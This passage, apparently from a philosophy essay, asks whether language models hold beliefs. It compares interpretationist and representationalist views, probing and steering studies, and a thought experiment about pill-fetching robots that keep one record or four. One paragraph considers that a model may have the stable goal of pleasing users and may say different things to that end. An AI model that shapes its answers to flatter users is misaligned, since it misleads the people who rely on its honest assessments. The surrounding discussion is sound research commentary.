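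The source of the information also matters when deciding whether a belief belongs to the model or to an instance. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that made a claim about cakes, they changed what it would do in every later conversation, whereas putting the same claim in a prompt changed only the conversations that contained the prompt. It is natural to attribute belief in the trained claim to the model and belief in the prompted one to the instance. Similarly, a model might believe that kidney disease becomes more common with age, while only an instance believes that a particular patient has it.

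*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) provides further evidence that some features of belief belong to the trained model. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but not have ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. The researchers used models' internal activity to estimate how well each belief would hold up alongside other claims that the model did not reject. They then challenged the beliefs in conversation. Among beliefs of similar probability, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The stability estimates, which were made outside these conversations, therefore helped to predict how much a belief would shift.

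Representationalists would look for states that carry the relevant information from one answer to the next. Within a conversation, stored results carry it. Separate conversations share only what the weights already contain, unless someone copies text between them. This favours treating each instance as the believer when a belief is formed by reasoning about a new case.

Personas cannot explain the branching results if the ordinary assistant gave all the answers. To test whether personas have their own beliefs about the world, an experimenter could copy a conversation about a patient, steer one copy towards Aura, and continue the other for the same length on a neutral subject. The experimenter would then offer both copies the same bets on kidney disease. If the copies differ only in what they say about themselves, an observer can ignore the persona when predicting the bets. If Aura regularly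 accepts bets that the assistant refuses, across many patients, the observer needs to know which persona is active. The observer would then have to check whether Aura assesses patients differently or is just more willing to gamble.

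## Whether predictive success is enough for belief

Philosophers disagree about whether an entity really has the beliefs an observer attributes to it, even when the observer has decided which entity to treat as the believer and those beliefs predict its behaviour well. They disagree especially when two systems behave alike but work differently inside.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* describes a robot that assists nurses and fetches pills from a drawer. Imagine two such robots, each run by a language model. One keeps a single record of where the pills are and uses it for everything. The other keeps four separate records, for fetching pills, answering questions, ordering stock and writing handover notes. All four happen to give the pills' location as the second drawer. Both robots have behaved alike for months, and an observer who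 attributes to each the belief that the pills are in the second drawer has predicted their behaviour perfectly.

Their behaviour would come apart in situations that haven't arisen yet:

| New situation | Robot with one record | Robot with four records |
|---|---|---|
| It finds the pills in a cupboard while fetching them, and a nurse later asks where they are | Says the cupboard | Says the second drawer |
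| An engineer wipes the record it uses for fetching | Loses the location for every task | Can't fetch the pills but still answers questions |
| Staff give it a new task, such as checking expiry dates | Goes to the second drawer | Has to search, because no record covers the task |

A designer could hide most of this by adding a program that copies every change to all the records and creates a record for each new task. The robots would then differ only if something broke.

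Without such a program, an observer can still learn something about the records from behaviour. Suppose staff sometimes move the pills, and each of the four records has an independent 90% chance of being updated after a move. The records still agree after a move if all or none of them are updated, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%. The probability that they agree after each of five moves is about 12%. If an observer initially thinks the two designs are equally likely and sees no conflict after any of the five moves, they should be about 89% sure that the robot has a single record. Months without a move provide no such evidence.

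### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to a dispute about whether language models are like photocopiers, which only pass on what people have written. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because an author used the name for him. But a language model can make up a name for something newly created, a name no author has used for that thing. How the name refers is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intends to refer to the thing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

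An interpretationist can say that both robots believe the pills are in the second drawer. But interpretationists also consider what a system would do, and the robot with four records would give nurses the wrong location after finding the pills in the cupboard. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman advise against dividing a system more finely than necessary, which suggests treating this robot as undivided while its records agree. With the copying program, an interpretationist has little reason to distinguish the robots. Interpretationists need constraints beyond fit with behaviour, as the bubble puzzle showed, but neither charity nor rationality depends on how many records a system keeps.

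Schwitzgebel also holds that belief depends on what is at the surface, but he counts conscious experience as part of the surface, along with behaviour. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, to think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and so on. An alien with all these dispositions would have the belief, however strange its internal workings were. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them extraverted, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever produced those dispositions.

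Schwitzgebel argues that if we said people with unusual internal workings only "schmelieve" things, we would need a third word for what believers and schmelievers share. We would use that word most of the time, because we usually care about what people will do and feel. He concludes that it would mean what we should have meant by "believe". The argument works well for the robot with the copying program, since the nurses only want to know where it will go and what it will tell them. Without the program, though, they have a practical reason to care how many records it keeps.

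Schwitzgebel treats a case where only some of the dispositions are present as in between believing and not believing. The robot that fetches pills from the cupboard but directs nurses to the drawer is such a case. Schwitzgebel recommends attributing beliefs in whatever way is good enough for the purpose at hand, so a nurse waiting for pills could say that the robot knows where they are, but a nurse asking for directions could not. An access table is more specific than "in between" because it lists the tasks in which the robot uses the new location.

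Schwitzgebel thinks that a robot without conscious experience could be at most an in-between believer, so he introduces "belief*", which requires only the behavioural side of belief. To have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, a language model must consistently say so when asked, use the fact when it is relevant to other questions, rarely deny it, draw the obvious conclusions from it, and keep doing all this unless it receives contrary evidence. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named iron as the element two places to the right of manganese, then settled on cobalt later in the same reply. Schwitzgebel judged that models of that time probably had beliefs* about well-known facts such as the capital of France, but not about the order of the elements. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested come closer to the standard in at least one respect, since their answers about a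 patient largely agree across framings.

### Whether this attributes too much

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to systems that may have nothing like them. Someone can explain a robot vacuum's route by saying it wants to clean the flat, but DeVita thinks that explanation doesn't describe reality. Calling a language model's states "beliefs" also suggests that they are the same kind of state as ours, and philosophers disagree about what ours are.

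An interpretationist can reply that we should attribute a belief only when doing so improves the explanation. If a vacuum turns whenever it hits a wall, that rule predicts its route, and attributing a desire for cleanliness adds nothing. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, by contrast, one number for each patient connected a model's stated probabilities with its bets and recommendations. On this view, the word "belief" need not imply consciousness. But readers may still take the word to imply more, and the asterisk may not prevent this, since Schwitzgebel expects people to stop pronouncing it.

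DeVita would describe models in neutral terms instead. In a "B-state", the counterpart of belief, a question picks out a set of possible worlds, and the system compares them with its information and answers with a certainty between 0 and 1. This description avoids psychological vocabulary but predicts less. A robot that is 90% certain that the pills are in the drawer is in the B-state even if it never looks there. To predict where it will look, DeVita would have to add a rule linking certainty to action, which would make the B-state very similar to a credence. The description also treats the two robots alike, unless the observer draws a separate diagram for each task.

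DeVita also rejects David Chalmers's proposal to attribute "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if it behaves as though it believed something. DeVita thinks this approach could miss rich internal states that are unlike ours. Representationalists also worry about relying on behaviour alone, but they look inside the system for states that deserve to be called beliefs.

### Four requirements on an inner state

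Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think behaviour is a poor guide to what language models believe. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and might not want it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model. They often use a probe, a small separate program, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true.

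According to Herrmann and Levinstein, an internal representation is more like a belief the better it meets four requirements. The robot with four records and a fragmented person, such as Lewis with his two maps of Princeton, do not meet all of them equally well:

| Requirement | What it demands | Robot with four records | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is right about things the system should know | Passes | Mostly passes |
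| Coherence | Its contents fit together and do not change with rewording | Passes until the pills move | Fails overall, but passes within each map |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects | Depends on how the records are coded | Unknown |
| Use | It guides what the system does | Each record guides one task | Each map guides some choices |

No single requirement is enough for belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had identified true sentences about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe can also detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour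 gets worse. For example, they could push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

Changing the only record to "cupboard" would redirect everything the first robot does, while changing one of the second robot's records would affect only one task. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a system could track the truth piecemeal, and they would say that such a system has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. A representationalist might be more willing to attribute a belief to the second robot if the copying program were running, because the four records would then function together as one.

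We cannot tell whether a system is fragmented by checking whether its records share a code. The second robot could write all four records in the same code, so that one probe could read them all, and the records would still disagree once the pills moved. Another system could use four different codes and still keep its records in agreement.

### Relaxing the requirements for people

Lewis plainly had beliefs about Princeton, so a standard that ruled them out would be too strict. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require perfect coherence, and accept that people fall short of it. But they require some coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way, and Lewis did not view Princeton in one way. It seems better to require coherence within each fragment.

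The requirement that a representation be used needs a similar change. Juliet's information about Romeo's number guides her at home but not in the phone booth, so a researcher should specify the conditions in which a representation ought to guide behaviour. The researcher has to choose the fragments and conditions before seeing the results, as with the rows of an access table. Each fragment should also guide several different choices, because a record that controls a single response could be just a reflex.

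The accuracy requirement can stay as it is, because Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only where they expect a system to have true beliefs. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. If neuroscientists discovered that the brain uses different codes for beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers, nobody would conclude that people lack either kind.

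### What researchers have found inside models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. The heads in the title are attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers trained probes on single heads and on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and their later behaviour changed reliably when the researchers pushed their activity along the directions they had found with the probes. Probes trained on varied material gave directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

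This is good evidence that models have representations of truth and use them. The moderate coherence is harder to interpret, because either the model or the probe could be responsible. Suppose a probe classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. If the model also gives conflicting directions to the cup after reading the different sentences, the inconsistency is probably in the model. If it gives the same directions after both, the probe has probably misclassified one of them.

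Similarly, changing a model's behaviour by steering does not show whether the model is like the robot with one record or the robot with four. To find out, a researcher would have to alter a representation while the model was answering questions, then check whether the same representation also guided its other tasks.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether a language model has inner representations and whether it has dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal activity classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

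The evidence about action is less clear. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models do not plan for the long term, but Goldstein and Levinstein can now point to coding agents that divide up large jobs, edit files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. We naturally explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the code and wants to achieve, although users set these agents' goals and the agents typically remember nothing from one session to the next.

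Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models, because a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. Another is to say that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it. The second response needs its own test, since it could otherwise be used to explain away any inconsistency. If a model is trying to please, its answers should change when the user's wishes change, but not when an experimenter rewords a question without revealing what the user wants to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They expect that, as researchers learn more about how models work, representationalists will find the question easier than interpretationists will.

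### Whether inner evidence can stand without behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that probes are too fragile for this purpose. What a probe finds depends on the concepts the researcher brings to it. In the Othello research, results differed greatly depending on whether researchers described squares by colour or by whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede also describe later work on truth that found two relevant directions instead of one. One of these depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily fail on negative ones.

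Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes, as a lawyer might treat a client as innocent. They don't see how a probe could reveal that a model's beliefs are fragmented either, because this requires observing the model in many contexts. They recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. An experimenter can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. In one study they cite, models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

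Friedman and Duede's way of separating belief from acceptance needs adjusting for fragmented believers. They say that beliefs stay the same across contexts while acceptance changes with the practical stakes, but a fragmented belief also varies with context. An experimenter can distinguish fragmented belief from acceptance by changing cues and stakes independently. Whether Juliet can use the number should depend on her cue, even if the prize stays the same. If she is instead showing acceptance, her behaviour should change with the stakes under the same cue. That change must also be larger than a steady credence would explain, since a bigger penalty makes any sensible agent more cautious.

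A defender of probes can reply that somebody has to think of the severe test. An experimenter could ask both robots thousands of questions without ever moving the pills, while a researcher who looked inside and found four records would know what to try. The researcher would still have to run the test, because a copying program could be keeping the records in agreement. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, so they could agree to this division of labour, although they would give behaviour the larger role.

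Xu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that models can fail unexpectedly in a similar way. Even when a model answered a factual question the same way every time, mild interference from the surrounding text could quickly change its answer. They therefore also check whether a model answers related questions coherently. For the robots, these could include which key opens the place where the pills are, or which shelf a nurse should restock. But if an experimenter asked only while the pills were still in the second drawer, both robots could answer every question correctly. To tell the robots apart, the experimenter has to let each one discover during one task that the pills are now in the cupboard, and then test it on another task.
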